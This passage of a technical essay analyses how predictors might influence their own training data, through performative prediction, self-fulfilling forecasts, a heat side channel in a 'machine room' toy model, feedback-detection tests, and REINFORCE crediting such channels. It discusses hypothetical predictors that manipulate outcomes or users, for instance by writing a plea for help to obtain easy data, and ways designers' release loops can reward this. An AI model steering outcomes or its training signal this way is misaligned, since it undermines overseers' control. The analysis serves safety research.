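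Offline training cannot distinguish between these goals, because they all lead to the same accurate answers on an archive that no model manages to disturb. Evan Hubinger, another participant, thinks it plausible that models which care about more than the current episode are simpler, and that training will therefore reach them even without an incentive. Wei Dai repeats the answer he gave Ofer, that gradient descent moves away from whatever reduces accuracy now. His answer holds only if the model acts on its concern for later episodes during training, because a model that finds no way to affect them from inside an offline run loses no accuracy by caring about them.

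### Training without regard to consequences

Scientist AI is designed to keep training from favouring a predictor that has preferences about outcomes. Bengio and colleagues therefore rule out favouring a predictor for the consequences of its answers, whether those consequences are actual, predicted or desired. An engineer choosing among saved versions must use measures computed from the fixed dataset, rather than error measured after release or a simulation's forecast of performance after release.

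The ban does not apply to the program that decides whether to release an answer. That program may withhold an answer because the predictor expects it to cause harm, as long as the criterion is explicit and open to audit.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition based on symmetry. It uses a fixed rule that rewrites every possible future, for example by swapping heads and tails for every coin not yet tossed. The rule must not change the past or the probability that any set of futures had before the data came in. A predictor is consequence-invariant if its prediction for an event always equals its prediction for the rewritten event. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its rewritten counterpart alike.

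In symbols, let σ be such a rule, x the context of a question, y the statement in question, and Q(y | x) the predictor's probability for y. Write σQ for the predictor that answers each question as Q would answer the rewritten one. For every permitted σ:

predictor: Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

objective: J(Q) = J(σQ)

training step: ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁)

J is the training objective, and ν gives the probability that a training step turns one predictor into another. The condition on ν means that a training step is as likely to turn Q into any given predictor as it is to turn σQ into that predictor's counterpart.

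An informal argument connects the symmetry to the ban. Suppose two predictors are equally accurate, but J gives Q₂ a higher value than Q₁ only because deploying Q₂ tends to produce heads and heads makes someone rich. If we swapped heads and tails, J would have to give the counterpart of Q₁ the higher value. But an invariant J gives each predictor the same value as its counterpart, so it would have to rank Q₂ both above and below Q₁, which is impossible.

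The Bayesian posterior, the ideal that Scientist AI approximates, has the symmetry because it follows from a prior and the fixed data, and rewriting the future changes neither. A predictor that gives everything the same probability also has the symmetry, so invariance does not imply accuracy. Bengio and colleagues impose the condition on training rather than on every predictor along the way, because a randomly initialised network will almost certainly make errors that break the symmetry.

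### The random walk

Their main example is a marker on the whole-number line that moves one step left or right at a time. The predictor publishes a probability that the next step will be to the right, and the true probability then equals that forecast, limited to the range from 1/4 to 3/4. Every forecast in this range is therefore accurate, so the predictor can push the marker either way and still be accurate.

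The symmetry is a mirror that swaps left and right by flipping all the future random bits and all the published forecasts. Let b(z) be the forecast at position z minus one half, so that a positive b pushes the marker to the right. An invariant predictor has to satisfy:

b(−z) = −b(z)

If the predictor forecasts 60 percent at position 3, it must forecast 40 percent at position −3. At position 0, it must forecast 50 percent. A predictor that steers towards position 5 would push right at both 3 and −3, which would violate the condition.

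The mirror allows a predictor to steer towards 0, because pushing left from 3 and right from −3 with equal strength satisfies the equation. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry gives no protection against a target that it leaves in place. It also allows a predictor to push the marker away from 0 as hard as it can, with forecasts of 75 percent on the right and 25 percent on the left. Under the quadratic rule, those forecasts score 0.625 on average, against 0.5 for a forecast of one half. So this mirror allows a predictor to make the walk more predictable, as long as it does so equally on both sides.

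In a variant of the example, the positions form a ring and the starting point shifts by an unknown random amount after deployment. An invariant predictor cannot distinguish one shift from another, so it cannot steer towards any particular position.

Bengio and colleagues say that protection gets stronger with the number of symmetries that map an outcome to a different one and can be expressed in the predictor's questions, but they do not analyse how many there are. The symmetry also depends on the prior. In the random walk, it works because they treat every published forecast as equally likely beforehand. They call the symmetry requirement strong and hard to check from a system's behaviour, though they think it should be possible to build an objective that meets it by definition. How the formal symmetry relates to the plain ban remains open. They use the symmetry to support a premise in a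 bound on how often training yields a dangerous predictor.

### Models that differ only in heat

Read literally, neither the ban nor the symmetry covers the machine room case. The ban concerns the consequences of deploying answers, but a team that prefers a model because its heat steadies the thermometer is selecting for a consequence of computing them, which occurs whether or not anyone releases the answers.

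More fundamentally, the symmetry fails to cover the case because Bengio and colleagues define a predictor as a function from questions to probabilities. A model at k = 0 and a model at k = 1 that always give the same answers are therefore the same predictor. A training process that always ends at k = 1 also counts as the same process as one that always ends at k = 0, so the definition gives no basis for objecting to either.

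The formal language can describe heat, since any statement about the world can be a variable in it, including how much power a computer drew at noon. But it has no link from the choice of model to that variable except through the released answers. Designers could add one by describing each model by its running time, power draw and memory use as well as its answers, and by extending the ban to the consequences of running the model, though they would still have to know what to include.

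Even then, the mirror might not help. A mirror that swaps warm and cool deviations from 20 degrees doesn't change the variance, and a steady room is its own mirror image, like position 0 in the random walk.

Scientist AI's protection against heat comes from its fixed dataset, and that protection lasts only as long as every choice in the process uses that dataset alone.

### When an offline pipeline is not offline

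"Offline" usually describes a single training run. A company that releases a model every few months also gathers data between runs, compares versions and decides what to keep. Each of these steps can reopen the path from the world back to the training signal.

Suppose model A has run in the machine room for a year at k = 0.8, and the designers train model B on that year's readings. The readings have a variance of 1.6 because of A's heat. Training on them doesn't favor versions of B that compute more, because every candidate is scored on the same readings. If the log also records A's workload, B may learn that a busy computer steadies the room, but training has not rewarded it for using that channel. B may also inherit a high k by starting from a copy of A's parameters, but this would happen whether or not the heat helped.

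Bengio and colleagues intend this kind of learning when they allow a later run to train on later observations. They even suggest setting up toy situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the data, so that the predictor can forecast the effects of its own answers.

Data that contain a predecessor's output need more care. Suppose two versions of a language model are in use, and people copy one version's text more often because it is more persuasive. The internet then contains more of that version's writing, so the next model, which learns to imitate internet text, becomes more like that version. This happens even though nobody measured persuasiveness and the dataset was fixed before the run. All four requirements of the feedback condition hold, and copying is how the training process gives credit.

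Bengio and colleagues correctly observe that a predictor gains nothing in its own run by manipulating the collection of future data. But over several releases, a tendency can spread if it leads to more copies of itself in later datasets. Their design should weaken this route because it records most text as a claim that somebody made, which the predictor has to explain rather than learn to imitate. They exclude from their analysis data that someone has selected to steer the resulting predictor.

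Choosing between checkpoints on live results gives credit more directly, as when an engineer runs each of two predictors alone in the room for a month. Two checkpoints with k = 0.2 and k = 0.8 that forecast equally well tie on the archive, but in such a trial their average squared errors are 3.4 and 1.6. They tie again if both run in the room at the same time, because they then get the same readings.

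Successive releases can have the same effect without anyone comparing checkpoints. Suppose a team trains a new model every quarter on a fixed archive. Before each run, it raises k by 0.1, and it reverts the change if the live error gets worse. Starting at 0.5, k reaches 1 after five releases, and the live error falls from 2.5 to 1. A quarter has about 2,160 hourly readings. If the readings are independent and normally distributed, the improvement from the first increase, 0.3, is about three times its standard error, so the team would usually notice it. The team's reviews formed an outer loop that followed the missing derivative, even though every gradient step used old labels.

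Later observations inform a successor when they are facts that every candidate has to account for equally. They select when they help determine which candidate or setting survives, based on what it or its predecessor brought about. One test is to imagine swapping the names on two models' live results. If the swap would change the next run's forecasts about the room, the results were informing it, and if it would make the next run favour the other model's settings, they were selecting.

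The two can combine. A successor that has learned from the log can predict for its designers that the live error would be lowest at k = 1. If they then set k to 1 for the next release, they are selecting for a predicted consequence. The ban in Scientist AI covers predictions in cases like this, at least where the consequence comes from released answers. The introduction on Bengio and colleagues' page for the paper lists a loop in which deployment outcomes shape the selection of future predictors among the things to avoid. So the requirement has to apply to the whole series of releases and to the people who choose between them.

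### Testing for feedback with random noise

In a large system of many connected models, engineers can't list in advance every path by which a deployed model affects its own data. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2014) develops a test for such feedback. Its example is a search engine that predicts which results are news, partly from how often people click on them. If the engine features the results it predicts to be news, people click on them more, and its next prediction for them goes up.

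The test adds a small random number to each prediction before the system uses it, and checks whether the next prediction depends on that number. Since the number is random, it can be related to the next prediction only if the published prediction had an effect. In the simplest version, raising today's prediction by one unit raises tomorrow's by β units, and the estimate of β is:

β = Cov(next prediction, noise) / Var(noise)

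The estimate's standard error is the square root of Var(next prediction) / (n · Var(noise)), where n is the number of cases. If predictions have a variance of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, then 50,000 cases give a standard error of about 0.045. Wager and colleagues improve the precision by first subtracting from tomorrow's prediction what today's already implies about it. They also extend the method to feedback that follows a curve or jumps at a threshold. Occasionally switching off the predictor would be a more direct test, but in a large system it may be unclear what should happen without it.

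Their pilot used a classifier running in a search engine and about 100,000 records from its logs. They fitted the model on half of the records and added artificial feedback to the other half, using about six rules that raised certain features after a high prediction. They then simulated five time periods with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The method recovered the general shape of the feedback, although the rules broke its assumption that feedback simply adds to the next prediction. The fit was imperfect, and they had specified where to expect a jump. Because they had added the feedback themselves, the pilot shows that the method can find feedback of a realistic size, but not that the live search engine had any.

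The method is attractive for side channels because it requires no theory of how the feedback travels, but it randomises only the published number. In the machine room, someone would add noise to a forecast after the computer had finished producing it, and nobody would read the result. The noise would not affect the heat or the temperature, so the test would find no feedback however strong the channel was.

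To detect the heat channel, engineers would have to randomise the computation and leave the forecast alone. They could run the model at k = 0.4 in some periods and k = 0.6 in others, chosen at random, with each period long enough for the previous one's heat to disperse. They would have to compare the average squared error, which falls from 2.8 to 2.2, as in the earlier comparison. A test on the mean temperature would not detect the channel, because the mean is 20 at both settings. With independent, normally distributed readings, about 635 hours at each setting would make the difference in average squared error three times its standard error, so the test would take about 53 days.

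Varying k tests only for effects of the amount of computation. Other channels might depend on when the model runs, which memory it uses or which machine it is on, and each of these would need its own randomisation. To look for channels nobody has thought of, engineers could randomise which complete model runs in which period or at which site, hold the published forecasts constant, and compare the labels. A difference would show that some path leads from the model to the labels, but not which one. Engineers could then narrow it down, for instance by running dummy operations on an idle machine to see whether heat alone produces the difference. A null result would rule out only effects of the models they tried that were large enough to detect in the time available.

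In a strictly offline run, the labels already exist and there is nothing to randomise. Engineers can check that the dataset is identical before and after the run and recompute the losses on another machine. The randomised test is useful between runs, to find out whether deployed models affect the data or the live scores that the next release will depend on.

The test also creates a risk, because it gives the engineers the derivative that backpropagation leaves out. They can use this result to close the channel by shielding the thermometer from the computer, but if they use it to choose k for the next release, the test becomes part of the training signal.

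## Online learning from prediction error

Suppose the designers of the machine room go back to live readings. Each hour the model makes a sealed forecast, the thermometer records the temperature, and gradient descent adjusts the parameters once. This is online learning, in which a model learns from data that arrive while it is in use.

The heat now affects the training data, but each update still treats its reading as a fixed number. With step size η, the expected changes in one hour are:

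change in m = −2η(m − 20)

change in k = 0

The forecast m moves towards 20 while k stays at its initial value, so the effect of the heat gets back into the training signal, but training assigns k no credit for it.

A small enough gradient step lowers the expected loss when the data do not depend on the model. Otherwise, each step relies on the next readings resembling the last ones, and it can fail to lower that loss however small it is, as happened with the electricity charge.

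### The performative risk

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this kind of problem its standard form. They describe the world by a distribution map D(θ), the distribution of the data that arise when model θ is in use. The performative risk is the model's expected loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) for data z drawn from D(θ)

This is the quantity written earlier as L(θ, θ). In the machine room it equals (m − 20)² + 4 − 3k.

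The map takes the model's parameters as its input, not its published forecasts, so it includes the effects of heat, timing and any other side channel, known or unknown. But Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same distribution, which would be false in a room whose walls store yesterday's heat.

A stable model, which is only the best for its own data, need not minimise the performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues show the gap between stable and optimal models with a biased coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1, the model's forecast for heads is 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX. The forecast pulls the coin towards itself with strength ε. The stable and optimal values of θ are:

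stable: θ = μ/(1 − ε)

optimal: θ = μ/(1 − 2ε)

Let μ and ε both be 0.2, and take a coin with X = 1. The stable model forecasts a 75 percent chance of heads, and the coin lands heads 75 percent of the time. The optimal model forecasts 83.3 percent, but the coin then lands heads only 76.7 percent of the time. Its expected squared error is still lower (0.183 versus 0.188) because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable.

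A model that starts at θ = 0 and refits after each round moves to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches the stable value of 0.25. It does not converge to the optimal value of 0.333, even though the coin responds to every forecast.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues call this procedure repeated risk minimisation: deploy a model, collect the data it produces, fit the best model to them, and deploy that one. Whether it converges depends on three numbers:

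- ε is how far the data distribution can move per unit change in the parameters.
- β is how quickly the gradient of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change.
- γ is how strongly the loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from their best values.

Each refit multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, refitting converges to a single stable model from any starting point. At a ratio of one half, ten refits shrink the distance to that model about a thousandfold.

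Perdomo and colleagues prove a similar result for repeated gradient descent, which takes one gradient step per deployment, but only when the predictor's influence on the data is weaker. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) shows that ε = γ/β is the exact threshold for gradient descent too.

If the loss has too little curvature, even a very weak influence on the outcome can prevent refitting from converging. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' counterexamples, the loss is βyθ, θ lies between −1 and 1, and the outcome y equals εθ. Unless θ starts at exactly zero, refitting makes it jump between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is.

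In the machine room, the loss is also flat in k, so all values of k fit equally well in a refit. If the designers retrain the network from scratch each time, its random initial parameters may determine k.

When retraining converges, the resulting model may have low or high performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L bounds how fast the loss can change with the data, so the two are close when influence is weak and curvature is strong. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* gives examples in which retraining converges to a stable model with the highest performative risk of any model. The same happens in the machine room, where the electricity charge drives k to 0, the value with the highest performative risk.

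### Learning under strong influence

It is a strong assumption that a forecast's influence is weak and smooth. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) points out that schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. In data from Wisconsin public schools, the graduation rate jumps at that cutoff, so a tiny change in a forecast can make a large difference to the outcome.

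With jumps like this, there may be no stable model. Suppose a model forecasts a number θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if θ is at most 1/2 and 0 otherwise. With repeated refitting, the forecast alternates between 0 and 1 and is wrong every time. If the model's influence is smooth, a stable model exists under mild conditions, but finding it may be infeasible. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding a stable model is as hard as finding Nash equilibria in general games, which is unlikely to have an efficient algorithm.

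Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by letting the learner choose at random among several models. They call such a mixture stable if no single model would have done better on the data the mixture produces. In the example with the jump, a learner could use θ = 0.5 and θ = 0.51 equally often. This mixture is almost stable, because its average squared error is about 0.255 and the best single forecast for the same outcomes, 0.5, has an error of 0.25.

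They prove that any no-regret learner produces a stable mixture in the long run, whatever the distribution map. The mixture gives equal weight to every model the learner has deployed. A learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the single model that would have done best on the same data. A no-regret learner's average regret per round goes to zero. For convex losses, online gradient descent with suitable step sizes is a no-regret learner.

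Regret, like backpropagation, does not account for influence. It compares models on the readings that actually occurred, even if another model would have produced different readings. In the machine room, a learner that runs at k = 0 and always forecasts 20 has an average regret near zero, although its average loss is 4 and could be 1.

Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025) study a different guarantee, which they call gradient equilibrium. A learner reaches it if the average of its gradients over the run goes to zero. Gradient descent can do this with a constant step size, whereas no-regret guarantees usually require shrinking steps, and neither property implies the other. For a single forecast m, the reason is simple. Each update changes m by −η times the gradient, so adding up T updates gives:

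average gradient = (first m − last m)/(ηT)

If m stays within bounds, the right-hand side goes to zero, so under squared error the average forecast approaches the average outcome. The calculation does not depend on where the outcomes come from, so it holds even if the model influences them. But it does not constrain k, whose gradient is zero at every step.

The no-regret method can require many deployments. For general convex losses, Farina and Perdomo's bound on the distance from stability falls as 1/√T, so a bound ten times tighter takes a hundred times as many models. Farina and Perdomo (2026) note in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that a large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release only a few dozen models a year. Their newer algorithm repeatedly shrinks the region of parameters left to search. For d parameters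 and an error tolerance δ, it needs roughly d log(1/δ) deployments, and they prove that at high accuracy no method can do much better in the worst case. If εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the resulting mixture gives a single stable model.

This algorithm needs fewer deployments, but it is still designed to reach stability. In the machine room, a model that forecasts 20 is already stable at k = 0, so the algorithm does not change it.

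A model's influence can also mislead designers about how well it will do elsewhere. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, distinguish effects on a sample, such as an app's existing users, from effects on the population of potential users. In their worst case, the sample shifts to match the predictions while the population shifts away from them. A milder version can occur in the machine room. A model running at k = 1 has an expected squared error of 1 in its own room, but the same forecasts would have an error of 4 in an identical room with an idle computer.

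### Estimating the missing term

A method that aims for the optimal model has to include the gradient term that accounts for the model's influence on the data. Izzo and colleagues' algorithm starts with several ordinary updates that ignore this influence. For each deployment, it estimates a summary of the data, such as the mean. It then compares the summaries from recent deployments to estimate how the data change with the parameters, and adds the resulting term to the direct gradient.

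In the machine room without an electricity charge, the ordinary updates never change k. Every deployment would therefore have the same k, so this algorithm could not detect k's effect by comparing deployments.

The charge happens to solve this problem. Suppose k starts at 0.5 and two ordinary updates lower it to 0.45 and then 0.4. The variance rises from 2.5 to 2.65 and then 2.8, which gives a slope of −3. Adding the charge's slope of +1 gives a total of −2, so the algorithm starts raising k. With the same step size, k rises by 0.1 per update and reaches 1 after six updates. This assumes that each deployment provides enough readings to measure the variance accurately and that the summary includes the variance, since the mean is 20 degrees every time.

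Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, ask when existing records are enough to learn how predictions affect outcomes. They train a second model to predict the outcome from the features of the case and the original prediction. If the original predictor always gives the same prediction for the same features, the records are generally not enough to separate the effect of the prediction from that of the features. They are enough if the predictions include some randomness. Under further assumptions, they are also enough if the predictions take only discrete values, or if the predictor is much more complex than the direct relationship between features and outcomes.

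The second model learns to describe how predictions influence outcomes, but its own training does not reward it for influencing them. Engineers could still use it to choose a predictor whose influence suits them. But it would not help them find the heat channel, because Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that a predictor affects the outcome only through its predictions. The second model could not distinguish a predictor that forecasts 20 degrees at k = 0 from one that forecasts 20 degrees at k = 1.

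### Do predictors choose convenient prophecies?

As in the bank example, any of several forecasts may come true if someone publishes it. A predictor that picked the one with the lowest expected error would steer the world towards whatever is easiest to predict.

A forum participant called interstice once argued that a powerful predictor would learn that its outputs affect events, so to be accurate it would have to give a forecast that remains true after people hear it. If several forecasts qualified, it would give the one that scored best. Suppose Bob suspects his colleague Alice of plotting against him and asks the predictor what she will do. If it forecasts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her, and she does denounce him. If it forecasts that she will support him, he makes peace with her, and she does support him. On this argument, the predictor would give whichever forecast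 led to the more predictable outcome.

interstice later withdrew the argument, using a model that draws its forecast at random from a probability distribution. The model gives future A a probability of 70 percent and future B 30 percent, and whichever it draws comes true. A therefore happens 70 percent of the time, which is the probability the model already gives it, so on average training leaves the split alone. This is so even if B is easier to predict. Training improves the model's account of each future without making it draw B more often.

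Suppose that filling in the details adds an average of 2 units of logarithmic loss under A and 1 unit under B. Predicting which future occurs adds 0.61 at a 70/30 split, so the expected total is 2.31. A model that always drew B would have a loss of 1, but the direct gradient on the split is still zero.

*Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* raises a similar worry about systems that learn by filling in missing parts of their data. Suppose operators ask such a system to complete a sentence naming a promising material for solar cells, then train it on articles about the material it names. If articles about pyrite are confusing and articles about hematite are clear, the system might answer "hematite" because the text that follows will be easier to predict. The post also describes a hypothetical side channel, in which thinking about a certain kind of zebra makes the computer's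 memory emit radio signals that eventually change the system's inputs.

In the comments on the post, interstice replies that gradient descent updates a system only towards what it actually observes. If "pyrite" was easy to predict, a confusing article about pyrite changes the parameters that predict the article, but not the ones that led to "pyrite". In another of the post's examples, the system writes an implausible plea for help so that someone will feed it an endless string of zeros. According to interstice, gradient descent discourages this because the plea itself is a bad prediction, even if the zeros are easy to predict.

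The post's author answers that faulty reasoning might lead to manipulation even if training doesn't reward it. Suppose a system thinks X is likely and Y is unlikely, and then learns that X causes Y. It should raise its estimate of Y, but it might lower its estimate of X instead. It would then avoid predicting "pyrite" because it finds the articles that would follow implausible. Interstice's reply does not rule this out.

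#### Falling into a prophecy

Most learning algorithms never compare self-fulfilling forecasts with one another. An exception is logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to logical statements. It explicitly searches for probabilities that are consistent with their own effects, which takes an enormous amount of computation, and designers can add a rule for choosing among them. Gradient descent moves each forecast towards what happened. It may settle on a self-fulfilling forecast, cycle between forecasts or wander.

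Treutlein and Hudson connect their stop-gradient result to performative prediction by showing that a performatively stable probability forecast is self-fulfilling. When repeated refitting or repeated gradient descent converges, it converges to such a forecast. Online learning from real outcomes has a stop-gradient built in, because the program receives each outcome as a recorded number. Designers who train on a differentiable simulation of their readers would have to add the stop-gradient themselves.

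In the earlier bank example, the starting point decided whether the forecast settled at 10 or 90 percent, and both scored equally well. To see what happens when the scores differ, suppose the true probability of a run becomes:

f(p) = p − (p − 0.3)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.95)

Forecasts of 30, 60 and 95 percent are now self-fulfilling. When a forecaster starts at 50 percent, a run happens in 49.1 percent of cases, so it lowers its forecast slightly. If it keeps taking small steps towards the observed outcomes, it settles near 30 percent, where its expected squared error is 0.21. The updates never take it to 95 percent, where the error would be less than 0.05.

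A sophisticated network might compute all three self-fulfilling forecasts internally and then pick one. The direct gradient would not, on average, tune this choice to reduce the loss. If the network picks 30 percent, a run happens 30 percent of the time, so the expected direct gradient is zero. The same is true at 95 percent, and neither result shows what the error would have been under the other choice.

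#### Sacrificing present accuracy

A predictor might also give a slightly wrong forecast now to make later outcomes easier to predict. Wei Dai's argument that online gradient descent leads away from such sacrifices is easy to check in a variant of the machine room where operators read the forecasts. Suppose a forecast that is w degrees too high, with w between 0 and 1, makes them run the cooling unit more evenly, which lowers the next hour's variance to 4 − 3w. A model that keeps making this error has an expected loss of:

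w² + 4 − 3w

The loss is 4 at w = 0 and 2 at w = 1, so the sacrifice would reduce the overall loss. But the direct derivative is 2w, so gradient descent takes w back to 0.

Wei Dai considers whether a model that cares about later episodes could be a local optimum, where gradient descent would get stuck. He thinks this is unlikely, because some parameters probably control how far ahead the model looks. Gradient descent could then gradually shorten that horizon until the model cared only about the current episode. Hubinger disagrees and thinks such far-sighted models may be simpler.

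### Smaller errors, smaller updates

The strongest reason to doubt that online gradient descent ignores the side channel is that its updates are partly random. Under squared error, larger forecast errors cause larger updates. A model that makes its surroundings predictable may therefore change more slowly, and training may spend more time near such models even if it never moves towards them on average.

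In the extreme case, as Paul Christiano observed, a model that gave itself zero loss would stop being updated. In the machine room, the errors shrink as k rises but never reach zero.

For this to matter, the errors have to move k at all. So far k has had no effect on the forecast, so its gradient has been zero on every reading and it has stayed exactly where it was. In a real network, parameters that control the amount of computation would often affect the answer too. Suppose the forecast is b + ak, where a is a fixed number and b is an adjustable offset. After each update, a separate calibration step resets b so that the forecast is again 20. If a reading exceeds the forecast by e, gradient descent changes k by:

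change in k = 2ηae

The error e is zero on average, so it still exerts no expected push on k. But its variance is 4 − 3k, so k takes a random walk whose steps are typically twice as long at k = 0 as at k = 1. A random walk with steps half as long takes about four times as many steps to cover the same distance.

Let p(k) be the density of the time that k spends near each value in the long run. If the steps are small and their size depends on where each one starts, the net flow of the walk past any point is proportional to:

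−d/dk [(4 − 3k) p(k)]

Assume that k turns back whenever it reaches 0 or 1. In the long run there can then be no net flow past any point, so (4 − 3k) p(k) must be constant. This gives:

p(k) = C/(4 − 3k), with C = 3/ln 4 ≈ 2.16

The density is inversely proportional to the variance and is four times as high at k = 1 (2.16) as at k = 0 (0.54). The walk spends 66 percent of its time above k = 0.5, and the average loss is 2.16, compared with 2.5 if it spent equal time at every value of k.

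This illustration uses an invented room rather than measurements from a training run, but it shows that a zero expected push does not rule out selection. Values of k that steady the room last longer because of that effect, so they get credit through persistence, as models do under Ofer's reset rule.

The effect also needs a lot of time and very little interference. With a = 1 and η = 0.005, the starting value of k stops mattering after about a thousand hourly updates. With steps a hundred times smaller, this would take ten thousand times as long, or about a thousand years. If the step size shrinks towards zero quickly enough during training, k stops moving before the long-run pattern appears.

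A small direct penalty on k can also cancel the effect. If the designers add a penalty of ck to the loss, each update also lowers k by ηc. Solving the same equation with this term included shows that k = 0 and k = 1 become equally likely when c = 6ηa², which is 0.03 for the values above. This is one percent of the error reduction of 3 gained by running at k = 1 instead of k = 0. A smaller step size requires a smaller penalty.

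How long k stays near a value depends on the size of the updates there, which need not match the recorded loss. Suppose the landlord adds a penalty of 5k to the model's recorded loss, using a meter outside the training program. The loss is then 6 at k = 1 and 4 at k = 0. Backpropagation doesn't include the penalty, so the updates are unchanged and k still spends most of its time at the high values, even though their recorded loss is now worse.

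The effect also depends on the loss and the optimiser. If the designers score the forecast by its absolute error, the gradient has the same size whether the forecast misses by one degree or by four. The random steps in k are then equally long everywhere, so k spends equal time at every value, even though a steadier room would still reduce the loss. Under squared error, optimisers that divide each update by the recent size of the gradients would also remove much of the effect.

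The slowing also occurs in the model with the 70/30 split. If gradient descent adjusts the log-odds of A, a typical step is η√(q(1 − q)), where q is the probability of A. This is 0.5η at an even split and about 0.1η when the model is 99 percent sure of either future. The split can therefore drift close to certainty and stay there for a while, but it slows down as much near A as near B, even though B's details are easier to predict.

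An experiment could look for persistence by training many copies of a model with the thermometer in the machine room and many with it across town. In the second group, the readings have a variance of 4 whatever k is, so k should spend half its time above 0.5, compared with two thirds in the first group. The experiment would need a large constant step size and a long run to tell the two groups apart.

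## Reinforcement learning from deployment outcomes

Suppose the model in the machine room chooses at random how much to compute before each forecast. With probability p it computes heavily (k = 1), and otherwise it hardly computes at all (k = 0). The forecast is 20 degrees either way. Heavy computation gives an expected squared error of 1 and light computation gives 4, so the expected loss is:

p · 1 + (1 − p) · 4 = 4 − 3p

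The derivative with respect to p is 1 − 4 = −3. Language models that reason in writing before answering already make this kind of choice, because each word they sample can prolong or end the reasoning.

Online gradient descent on the prediction error leaves out this derivative. Reinforcement learning can capture it, because it makes an action more likely if a high reward followed it and less likely if a low reward did. The reward can be minus the squared error, so the labels and score stay the same and only the update rule changes.

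### The score-function estimator

Let π(x; θ) be the probability that a model with parameters θ makes choice x, and let q(y | x) be the probability density of the reading y after that choice. All the physics of the room is in q. If f(y) is the loss, then:

average loss = Σₓ ∫ f(y) π(x; θ) q(y | x) dy

Only π depends on θ, and dπ/dθ equals π times the derivative of log π. Therefore:

d(average loss)/dθ = average of f(y) · d log π(x; θ)/dθ

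This is the score-function estimator, which reinforcement learning researchers call REINFORCE. The learner makes a choice and, once the loss is recorded, multiplies the loss by the derivative of that choice's log-probability. This calculation requires the learner's own probabilities and the recorded loss, but not q.

In the machine room, the derivative of the log-probability is 1/p for heavy computation and −1/(1 − p) for light computation. The average is:

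p · (1/p) · 1 + (1 − p) · (−1/(1 − p)) · 4 = 1 − 4 = −3

Training therefore raises p, although the learner has no model of the heating.

*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) contrasts the score-function estimator with pathwise estimators, which differentiate through the steps that lead from the parameters to the cost. Backpropagation through a prediction loss is pathwise, so it can only follow steps that are in the program. The score-function estimator uses only the cost's final value, which can come from a black box such as a physical system.

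A stop-gradient doesn't protect against this update, because no derivative passes through the room for it to block. Sealing the forecast doesn't protect against it either, but a simulator that leaves out heat still does.

### Variation and noise

If p is exactly 0 or 1, the model always makes the same choice, so training has no outcomes from the alternative to compare. Learning is also slow when p is close to 0 or 1, because models usually set such a probability through its log-odds, and the derivative of the loss with respect to the log-odds is −3p(1 − p). This derivative is −0.75 at even odds but only about −0.03 when the model computes heavily one time in a hundred.

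The estimator can even have the wrong sign when a parameter limits what the model can try. In an example from *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, the cost is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and θ. The average cost rises by 1/2 for each unit increase in θ, but the estimator gives −1/2 because it only reweights outcomes that are already possible and leaves out the new ones that a higher θ would allow.

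Noise is the more common obstacle. With normally distributed readings and p = 0.5, the estimate from one forecast has a standard deviation of about 9.6, more than three times the size of the derivative. The learner needs about 93 forecasts before the average estimate is three standard errors from zero. Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from the loss reduces the noise without changing the expected estimate, because the derivative of the log-probability averages zero. If the baseline is the average loss, 2.5, the learner needs only 68 forecasts.

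Loss terms that the choice doesn't affect make this much harder. Suppose the recorded loss also includes the squared errors of forecasts for 100 other rooms, each with a variance of 4. Even with the average subtracted, the learner would need nearly 12,900 hourly forecasts, or about a year and a half. The expected update still favours heavy computation, but noise could easily hide this in a short training run.

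### What an episode boundary does

An episode is a stretch of activity over which the update rule adds up rewards and credits them to the choices made during it. Suppose heat takes an hour to affect the room and heavy computation now carries an electricity charge of 1. If an episode lasts one hour, the charge falls in the current episode, but the benefit of 3 arrives in the next. The derivative of the current episode's loss with respect to p is +1, so training pushes p towards 0.

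In a two-hour episode, the model may pay the charge twice, but the heat from the first hour steadies the second. The derivative is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so training raises p. For an episode of T hours it is:

T − 3(T − 1) = 3 − 2T

Both cases have the same room, model and hourly loss. An engineer who lengthened the episodes for an unrelated reason would reverse what training favours.

Without the charge, the derivative in a one-hour episode is zero. Heat from the previous episode still affects the loss, but the model draws its new choice independently of that heat, so the average loss is the same for both options.

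Other update rules can also credit effects across the boundary, as Ofer's reset rule does. Krueger and colleagues tested several update rules on a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point at the next step, so constant cooperation earns 0 per step and constant defection earns −1/2. They wanted agents to consider only the current reward and therefore defect.

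REINFORCE agents almost always learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added a slower REINFORCE process that adjusted the agent's parameters to maximise the total reward over the last T steps. Agents cooperated only when T was greater than 1, as one would expect from the calculation for the machine room.

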